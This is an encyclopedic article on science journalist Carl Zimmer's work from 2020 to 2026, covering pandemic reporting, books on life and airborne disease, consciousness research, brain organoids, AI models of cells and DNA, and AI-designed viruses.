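Zimmer began covering the pandemic for the Times in March 2020. *Coronavirus Vaccine Tracker* (Zimmer, Corum and Lee, 2020) started on June 10, listing the vaccines in development and how far each had got in testing. Jonathan Corum, a graphics editor, designed the tracker and kept adding maps and illustrations of how each vaccine worked. According to Zimmer's CV, it drew more than 26 million views.

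The New York Times' *Coronavirus Vaccine Tracker* (2020) sorted vaccines by trial phase. Phase 1 trials test safety and dose in a few people, Phase 2 trials involve hundreds, and Phase 3 trials give thousands either the vaccine or a placebo to see who falls ill. By mid-December the tracker listed 63 vaccines in human trials, 18 of them in Phase 3. Companies often combined phases to save time, and the tracker counted a Phase 1/2 trial under both, so the phase totals add up to more than the number of vaccines. China and Russia had authorised some vaccines before Phase 3 results came in, and the tracker listed these under early or limited use and warned of the risks.

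It also gave readers enough numbers to check a company's claim. Moderna's trial had two groups of about the same size. Of the 196 people who caught Covid-19, 185 had received the placebo and 11 the vaccine. The efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevented, or 1 − 11/185, which is 94.1 percent. The page changed almost daily, and the heading of the Moderna entry still had 94.5 percent, from the company's preliminary data, though the text below it was correct.

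By the new year Zimmer was more worried about delivery. "But vaccines don't save lives. Vaccination campaigns do," he wrote in his newsletter on January 1, 2021. American officials had promised 20 million vaccinations by then, but fewer than 2.8 million people had received a shot. He thought it bizarre to spend more than ten billion dollars on developing vaccines and only a few hundred million on distributing them. Two weeks later, Zimmer, LaFraniere and Weiland (2021) reported in *Johnson & Johnson Expects Vaccine Results Soon but Lags in Production* that production was behind schedule for a vaccine that might need only one dose and an ordinary refrigerator.

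### Is a virus alive?

The coronavirus was also a good subject for *Life's Edge* (2021), which Zimmer had started before the pandemic. The book is about what it means to be alive, a question to which biologists have given hundreds of answers. In a widely used definition drawn up for NASA in the 1990s, the biochemist Gerald Joyce and others described life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution.

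The coronavirus meets half of that definition. It evolves quickly, and the variant that spread through Britain in December 2020 had 23 mutations that separated it from the first samples from Wuhan. But a virus takes in no food and can't copy its genes until it enters a cell and uses the machinery there. By a strict reading of the definition, it isn't alive, though "self-sustaining" is hard to define, since tapeworms can't live without a host either and nobody doubts that they are alive.

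Unlike a virus, a red blood cell burns sugar for energy, and it keeps itself in working order for about four months. But a mature human red blood cell has discarded its DNA, so it can't divide or evolve. The definition therefore excludes viruses because they have no metabolism and red blood cells because they have no genes, even though both behave in very lifelike ways. Dropping either requirement would let in many things that seem dead, such as crystals that grow or flames that burn fuel.

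Zimmer comes to sympathise with the philosopher Carol Cleland, who thinks biologists should stop trying to define life for now. A definition only records how people use a word. Before chemists knew about molecules, they could describe water as clear and wet, but that would not tell them that ice was the same substance or that a clear acid was a different one. To know that, they needed a theory of matter. Biologists have no such theory of life, and they have only one example to generalise from, because every organism they have studied descends from the same ancestor.

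The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that defining life is either impossible or pointless, because different sciences need different definitions and have no reason to agree on one. For most of biology he is probably right. Virologists understand in detail how a coronavirus copies itself, and they would learn nothing more by deciding whether to call it alive. Borderline cases don't make the category useless, because we can still tell clearly living things from clearly nonliving ones.

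The question matters more to people looking for life elsewhere. In April 2025 Zimmer reported that astronomers had found possible signs of a gas in a distant planet's atmosphere. On Earth, the gas comes mostly from marine microbes. Other astronomers soon argued that the signal was too weak to count as a detection. Even if the signal were clear, astronomers would still need to find out what else could make the gas, and a better theory of life would help.

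### Disease in the air

*Air-Borne* (2025) is about how health experts mistakenly played down airborne infection for most of a century. Physicians once blamed many diseases on bad air. In 1910, after germ theory had taken hold, the American public health official Charles Chapin argued that most infections spread by contact or by drops that fall within a few feet of a cough. He wanted people to wash their hands and stop worrying about the air, and his view became standard.

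In the 1930s William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, showed that large drops fall, but small ones dry out before they land and leave particles light enough to drift. A small drop's falling speed increases with the square of its width. In still air, a drop 100 micrometres across falls from mouth height to the floor in about six seconds, while one of 5 micrometres takes more than half an hour. In a real room, air currents keep the smaller drop up for longer.

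Wells and his wife Mildred, a physician, tried to stop measles in Philadelphia schools by killing germs in the air with ultraviolet lamps, and far fewer children caught it in the classrooms with lamps. Other researchers repeated the test in schools in upstate New York and got disappointing results, perhaps because the children also met on school buses. Wells and the physician Richard Riley then piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Baltimore to cages of guinea pigs. Dozens of the animals caught tuberculosis, but none did in a second set of cages, where ultraviolet light treated the air first.

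By 2020 hospitals accepted that tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox spread through the air, but most health authorities still thought that colds, flu and the new coronavirus travelled mainly in large drops. On March 28 the World Health Organization posted on social media that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne".

Eighteen days earlier, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale had rehearsed for two and a half hours in a church hall in Washington State. One of them had what seemed to be a cold. County health officials later found that 53 of the 61 (87 percent) had confirmed or probable Covid-19. Three went to hospital and two died. Zimmer opens the book with this choir. One person was unlikely to have sprayed large drops on 52 others, most of whom sat out of range. Shelly Miller and colleagues modelled the air in the hall and concluded that the virus had most likely spread through shared air.

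The evidence for airborne spread is not conclusive. The singers had also shared snacks and stacked chairs, so some could have caught the virus by touch. In 2023 Christopher Axon and colleagues pointed out that symptoms began a median of three days after the rehearsal, when five was more typical of the early virus. They suspected that several singers had arrived already infected. If they were right, the outbreak is weaker evidence of how much virus one person can spread. It would still be odd for so many people to fall ill from touch or large drops alone, and other outbreaks and animal experiments also point to airborne spread.

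In April 2024, as Zimmer reported in the Times, the World Health Organization stopped dividing "droplets" from "aerosols" at 5 micrometres and described all diseases carried by either as spreading "through the air". The old cutoff had little to do with how far a particle can float. Katherine Randall and colleagues traced it in 2021 to tuberculosis research, where particles have to be about that small to reach the deepest parts of the lungs.

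The Associated Press called *Air-Borne* "gripping". Its main weakness as an argument is that readers who know how the story ends may find the doubters more foolish than they were. Airborne infection is hard to prove, because people who share air usually share surfaces and conversation too. But health officials had far less reason to be certain in March 2020 than their announcement implied, and the mistake mattered in practice because opening a window helps clear the air in a room and washing hands doesn't.

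### Teaching

Zimmer has also taught at Yale since 2006, when he began a yearly workshop that teaches science graduate students to write for the public. In 2009 he added an undergraduate seminar on writing about science and the environment. Yale appointed him adjunct professor in the department of molecular biophysics and biochemistry in 2016, though on his biography page Zimmer dates the appointment to 2017, when he started teaching the department's science communication course. From 2022 to 2025 he also taught "Biology, the World, and Us", a lecture course for 200 students not majoring in biology.

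His textbooks are for the same two audiences. *The Tangled Bank* (2009) is for students who don't plan to become biologists, and Zimmer describes it as the first evolution textbook for them. *Evolution: Making Sense of Life*, which he wrote with Douglas Emlen, is for students who do, and reached its fourth edition in 2025. For years he assigned the annual anthology *The Best American Science and Nature Writing* to his writing students, and in 2023 he edited it.

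### Awards

The two awards for 2021 below, including the Pulitzer, went to The New York Times, not to Zimmer personally, for work he did with many other journalists.

| Year | Award | For |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | American Association for the Advancement of Science, journalism award | The Loom |
| 2007 | National Academies Communication Award | Coverage of evolution and other biology in the Times |
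| 2009, 2012 | American Association for the Advancement of Science, journalism award | Articles in the Times |
| 2015 | National Association of Biology Teachers, Distinguished Service Award | Service to biology education |
| 2016 | Stephen Jay Gould Prize, Society for the Study of Evolution | Advancing public understanding of evolution |
| 2017 | Online Journalism Award, explanatory reporting | *Game of Genomes* |
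| 2019 | National Academies Communication Award | *She Has Her Mother's Laugh* |
| 2019 | Science in Society Journalism Award, National Association of Science Writers | *She Has Her Mother's Laugh* |
| 2021 | Online Journalism Award, general excellence | A group of Times projects that included the vaccine tracker |
| 2021 | Pulitzer Prize for Public Service | The Times's coverage of the pandemic |

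## Reporting on consciousness, brain tissue and AI, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, the month Zimmer renamed his column Origins, more than 800 people filled a Greenwich Village auditorium to hear the results of a test between two theories of consciousness. One speaker was David Chalmers, the philosopher who had discussed uploading at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch had bet him some fine wine that within 25 years scientists would find a neural correlate of consciousness, meaning activity in particular neurons that a conscious experience depends on. According to Zimmer (2023), Koch admitted on stage that drink and enthusiasm had fuelled the bet.

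### Two theories in one experiment

According to Global Workspace Theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France, most sensory signals never reach awareness. A person becomes conscious of one only when the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to many other regions. Supporters of Integrated Information Theory, which Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin developed, start from the observation that experience is full of detail but feels like a single whole. They therefore look for a network of many specialised parts that share information, and they think the best candidate is at the back of the brain.

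The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree in advance what each result will mean and neutral researchers do the experiment. Volunteers looked at faces, letters and shapes and pressed a button when they saw certain ones. The researchers measured blood flow in some brains and magnetic fields in others, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of people preparing for epilepsy surgery. The last column below follows the paper they published in Nature in April 2025.

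| Theory | Where activity should be clearest | When | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Workspace | Front of the brain | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some information about the picture at the front, but little sign of the second burst |
| Integrated Information | Back of the brain | For as long as the picture is visible | Lasting activity at the back, but regions there did not stay in synchrony as expected |

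Neither side conceded, and Scientific American called the result effectively a draw. Koch still lost his bet with Chalmers, since nobody had found a clear neural correlate of consciousness, and he gave Chalmers a 1978 Madeira. They then bet again, double or nothing, with a deadline of 2048.

Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for Nature and doubted that it meaningfully tested the two theories. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called Integrated Information Theory pseudoscience. In his follow-up, Zimmer (2025) explains one of their complaints, which is that if any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

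"Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory whose supporters had just agreed to a public test and got one of their predictions wrong. But the critics have a good point about the experiment. The psychologist Joel Snyder told Zimmer that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Tononi's supporters expected lasting activity at the back of the brain, which could also occur if they were wrong about what consciousness is.

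The first of Zimmer's two articles gives 256 participants and a start date of May 2022 for data collection, but the second gives 267 volunteers and a start date of late 2020 for the scanning. The Nature paper gives 256 participants.

Zimmer (2026) took up the study of infants, who can't be asked to press a button, that October in "Are Babies Conscious?". He begins with a test that doesn't require the person to answer. A scientist repeatedly plays three low tones followed by a high one, then plays four low tones in a row. The brain typically responds to the odd sound with a brief blip.

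### Brain tissue in dishes and in mice

Knowing what signs of consciousness to look for is even harder with a piece of tissue. Zimmer (2025) described racks of brain organoids in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard, each a cluster of up to two million human brain cells no bigger than a peppercorn. Arlotta's group made the oldest in 2018 by using chemicals to turn volunteers' skin cells into the cells from which a fetal brain grows. The organoids kept maturing for years, and the neurons in a five-year-old organoid resembled those of a five-year-old child.

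The resemblance is between single cells. Organoids have very little in common with a functional human brain, according to Scientific American's *'Mini brains' kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*. They are useful for experiments that nobody could do on a person. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford grew organoids with the mutation behind Timothy syndrome, a rare condition that causes a form of autism, and found a drug that corrected the faulty wiring. The group also joined four organoids into a model of the pathway that carries pain from the skin to the brain. When the researchers added the molecule that makes chillies hot, signals travelled along the whole chain.

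Feng Guo at Indiana University tried using an organoid as part of a computer. He turned recordings of eight people saying vowels into electrical signals and fed them to the organoid, then trained an ordinary computer to sort the recordings using the organoid's responses. The computer did fairly well after two days. Some start-ups now promise "organoid intelligence", a term Pașca considers ludicrous for cells in a dish. Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist, expects the approach to fail because neurons evolved for specific biological tasks.

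Arlotta, Pașca and 15 other scientists called that week for worldwide oversight of the research. One of them, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, thinks the most important question is whether an organoid can suffer. He argues that the pain model can't suffer, because it fires in response to a molecule but has no way to feel discomfort. He would worry more about a larger system with memory, which might remember pain and dread its return.

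Zimmer also mentions a 2024 declaration by hundreds of scientists that honeybees and many other animals may be conscious. An organoid can have more neurons than a bee, but that is weak evidence that organoids are conscious, since a bee's neurons are arranged in a particular way and connect to eyes, wings and a body that the bee has to keep alive. The reporter Nasser (2026) asked similar questions in the Radiolab episode *Brain Balls* and listed Zimmer's article and *Life's Edge* among the sources.

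Pașca's next experiment did give human neurons a body. In September 2026, Zimmer (2026) and Carolyn Johnson reported that Pașca's team had created mice with millions of human neurons in their brains to study brain disorders. Pașca asked whether the animals would "do better than other mice". A normal mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, so a few million human ones are a noticeable share. Hyun's question is partly settled for these animals, because a mouse can already suffer and remember, but it is still unknown whether the human cells change what the mouse feels or understands.

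### Models that learn from cells

Meanwhile, some biologists were using AI to study cells of every kind. In "A.I. Is Learning What It Means to Be Alive", Zimmer (2024) begins with a French doctor who came down from the Andes in 1889 and found that his red blood cells had increased by 42 percent. Biologists took another 134 years to find the kidney cells, called Norn cells, that release the hormone responsible. Zimmer writes that computers at Stanford then discovered Norn cells on their own in six weeks.

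The Stanford program, which Rosen, Roohani and colleagues describe in *Universal Cell Embeddings*, trained on data from 33 million cells without cell-type labels. The data were mainly each cell's messenger RNA, the working copies a cell makes of the genes it is using. In training, the software usually hides some of the genes in a cell's record, has the model predict them from the rest, and uses the errors to adjust the model. To predict well, the model has to learn which genes tend to be active together, which depends on the type of cell.

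The finished model places each cell in a space with many dimensions, where cells that use their genes in similar ways lie close together. The cells formed more than 1,000 clusters, which matched types that biologists already knew. Cells also grouped by which of the embryo's three layers they came from. The model could also identify many cell types in a species it had not been trained on, such as the naked mole rat.

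Zimmer's comparison of 134 years with six weeks is unfair to the biologists, who had already collected and measured the cells. Somebody also had to know what a Norn cell was to recognise one in a cluster. The model's more original result was to group some cells from the lungs and other organs with the Norn cells. Katalin Susztak, who studies Norn cells, doubted that these were real Norn cells because nobody has found the hormone in those organs, but she wanted to check them.

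GeneFormer, a model built by Christina Theodoris, has better support because her team tested its predictions in living cells. It predicted that shutting down a gene called *TEAD4* would badly disrupt heart muscle cells, and when the team shut it down, the cells beat more weakly. The model also identified four genes to suppress in diseased heart cells, and suppressing two of them improved the cells' contractions.

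Zimmer also included some poor results. Kasia Kedzierska at Oxford and her colleagues tested GeneFormer and a similar model, scGPT, on unfamiliar data without further training. On five datasets, according to Microsoft, both models grouped cells by type less well than conventional methods. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested AI models on a harder task, predicting what happens when researchers switch two genes on or off together. None of the models did better than adding up the effects of changing each gene alone.

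These results matter for the "virtual cell", a simulation good enough to replace many experiments. Several of Zimmer's sources hoped to build one, but it is still a goal. In August 2026 Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) described a proposed "digital organism" that would let researchers try out a drug or a genetic change before testing it in the real world. Greenwood's *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* (2026) reported that the Arc Institute announced the winners of its annual virtual cell competition that November. Zimmer published an article the same month on what virtual cells could do for medicine.

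The physicist Sara Walker warned Zimmer in 2024 that such models might never explain what life is, because biologists may not yet know which data to collect. Another approach is to build a cell. In July 2026, Zimmer (2026) reported that a team at the University of Minnesota had mixed dozens of ingredients to make simple cells that feed, grow and reproduce.

### AlphaGenome and the leukaemia test

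AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind published in Nature in January 2026, works on DNA rather than whole cells. Two of the company's scientists had earlier won a share of a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Zimmer (2026) explains that DNA is messy partly because cells often skip parts of a gene as they read it, which biologists call splicing, and so make different proteins from the same gene. The stretches of DNA that control a gene can also be thousands or even millions of letters away from it.

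AlphaGenome takes in a million letters of DNA at a time. It predicts thousands of kinds of measurement along that stretch, including how much RNA a cell makes from each gene and where it splices the RNA. To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher runs the program on the normal and mutated sequences and compares the results. It equalled or beat the best rival program in 25 of 26 evaluations of such estimates, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*.

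Zimmer's main example is *TAL1*, a gene that helps immune cells mature and then shuts down. In some people with leukaemia, mutations about 8,000 DNA letters away keep the gene on, and the cells multiply out of control. Marc Mansour, a haematologist at University College London, spent years working out how. He and his colleagues reported in 2014 that the mutations insert a few letters that happen to form a binding site for a protein called MYB, creating a new switch for the gene.

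DeepMind's researchers put one of these mutations into the sequence and asked for predictions in a type of blood-forming cell, the closest match they had to the cells where the leukaemia starts. AlphaGenome predicted more RNA from *TAL1* and, at the mutation, chemical tags typical of an active switch, which experimenters had also seen there. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, the researchers also tested *TAL1* mutations at other positions and compared each with scrambled sequences of the same length, to check that the program wasn't reacting to just any change in the DNA.

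Mansour told Zimmer the result was "quite mind-blowing". But DeepMind had chosen a gene whose story was already known, and 8,000 letters is a short distance for this program. Mansour said its predictions get worse with distance from a gene. A switch more than a million letters away wouldn't fit into the same stretch of input as the gene.

Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins, saw no value in such programs and thought that "a lot of smart people" were wasting their time. He distrusts the training data because, after 25 years, biologists still don't agree on where all the splice sites in the human genome are, and databases list different ones. If researchers train and test a program on lists that share the same false sites, a high score comes partly from learning the mistakes. His argument is weaker for *TAL1*, where Mansour's experiments provide an independent check.

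Mark Gerstein, whose Yale laboratory analysed Zimmer's genome in 2016, was milder. He expected to use AlphaGenome but said, "This is not AlphaFold, and it's not going to win the Nobel Prize." Katherine Pollard of the Gladstone Institutes called the model state of the art but said doctors couldn't use it on patients, because it predicts the effect of one mutation in one standard genome and any two people differ at millions of places.

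Pollard's objection matters most for medicine, and there is evidence for it. In 2023 two groups, led by Nilah Ioannidis and Sara Mostafavi, tested Enformer, AlphaGenome's predecessor, on real people's DNA. Enformer often failed to predict even which of two people would have the more active gene.

Researchers have put AlphaGenome to more limited uses. In August 2026, *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome* used it to examine variants near genes that may raise the risk of colorectal cancer. AlphaGenome had no colon-specific predictions for one type of measurement, so the researchers used all 546 available cell types and checked that the ones most like gut tissue gave similar results. A March 2026 assessment, *AlphaGenome*, lists splicing that varies between tissues as another difficulty.

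In February 2026, Larry Moran, a biochemist at the University of Toronto, read a printed version of Zimmer's article on AlphaGenome that left out the scientists' doubts. Disappointed, he wrote in *Carl Zimmer writes about AlphaGenome* (2026), a post on his blog Sandwalk, that Zimmer had gone along with the hype. He then found the online version, which included the quotations from Salzberg and Gerstein and Mansour's warning that scientists still have to go to the lab. He judged this version far more accurate and assumed that somebody had cut the printed one without Zimmer's approval.

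Moran is right that the cuts changed the article, although by his own account the printed version still ended by saying that a patient's whole genome is beyond AlphaGenome. He also thinks it is misleading to say that splicing can produce hundreds of proteins from one gene, and he thinks most of the DNA that controls a gene is close to it. Both passages he objected to are also in the online version, so restoring the sceptics didn't address these objections. Moran has a stake in this, since he wrote a book arguing that most human DNA is junk.

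### AI-designed viruses and biological weapons

In his 2012 talk at the Singularity Summit, Zimmer discussed how people might use viruses. On August 6, 2026, he reported that scientists had used AI to create viruses not found in nature. They were phages, which infect only bacteria. According to CAS, 16 of nearly 300 designs produced working viruses.

Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist at the University of Manchester, told Zimmer that this was "an important milestone", a comment that Smithsonian Magazine repeated. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called it an early proof of concept because the researchers used a small, well-known phage and harmless laboratory bacteria. Zimmer raised the possibility that someone could eventually use the technology to invent dangerous pathogens. A phage that kills bacteria in a dish is still far from being either a dangerous pathogen or a medicine.

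In October, sooner than the expert's caution might suggest, a start-up called Radical Numerics announced that a patient with a deadly bacterial infection had received an AI-designed phage. Treating one patient can't establish that a therapy works. Less than three weeks later, Zimmer (2026) reported that the company had acknowledged it did not do the work alone. The Times had covered the original announcement, so he was also correcting his own newspaper's coverage.

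The possible use of AI for weapons had come up in his 2024 article on cell models, when more than 80 biologists and AI experts called for regulation to prevent it. In September 2026 he wrote about AI queries from abroad and fears of a biological weapons race. He noted that biosecurity experts had warned in April about how easily people could get dangerous advice from chatbots. In June, scientists and AI executives had asked for new controls on DNA manufacturing.

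The evidence on how much chatbots help has shifted. In January 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that teams planning a hypothetical attack did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training. Queries from abroad are a reason to watch more closely, but they show interest and are only weak evidence that the person asking could make a weapon.

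### Anthropic's laboratory

Anthropic had also opened its own biology laboratory in the spring of 2026. In September it announced the lab's first discovery, viral genes for enzymes that work in a new way. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had searched a huge DNA database. The company's scientists did not know what the enzymes do.

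Zimmer covered the announcement on September 24 and the doubts about it three days later. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Hunt (2026) was still reporting on the dispute on October 8 in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

If Rodríguez Mestre is right, Anthropic was not the first to notice the enzymes. The agents might still have found them independently, which would be an impressive search. The headline of Zimmer's second article asked whether it was a discovery "on its own", and the answer also depends on how much the company's biologists did in choosing where to look and which results to pursue. In 2024, Zimmer had used the same words about the Stanford computers and Norn cells without raising that question.

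Zimmer says on his Times author page that he has no financial ties to companies he may write about in his biotechnology coverage, and that a true picture of research includes "failures and conflicts". In his articles on consciousness, organoids, cell models and AlphaGenome, he makes no statement of his own about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or about losing control of AI. The dangers he raised in 2024 were weapons and loss of privacy, since a model trained on a person's genome and cells could reveal intimate facts about that person to the model's owner.
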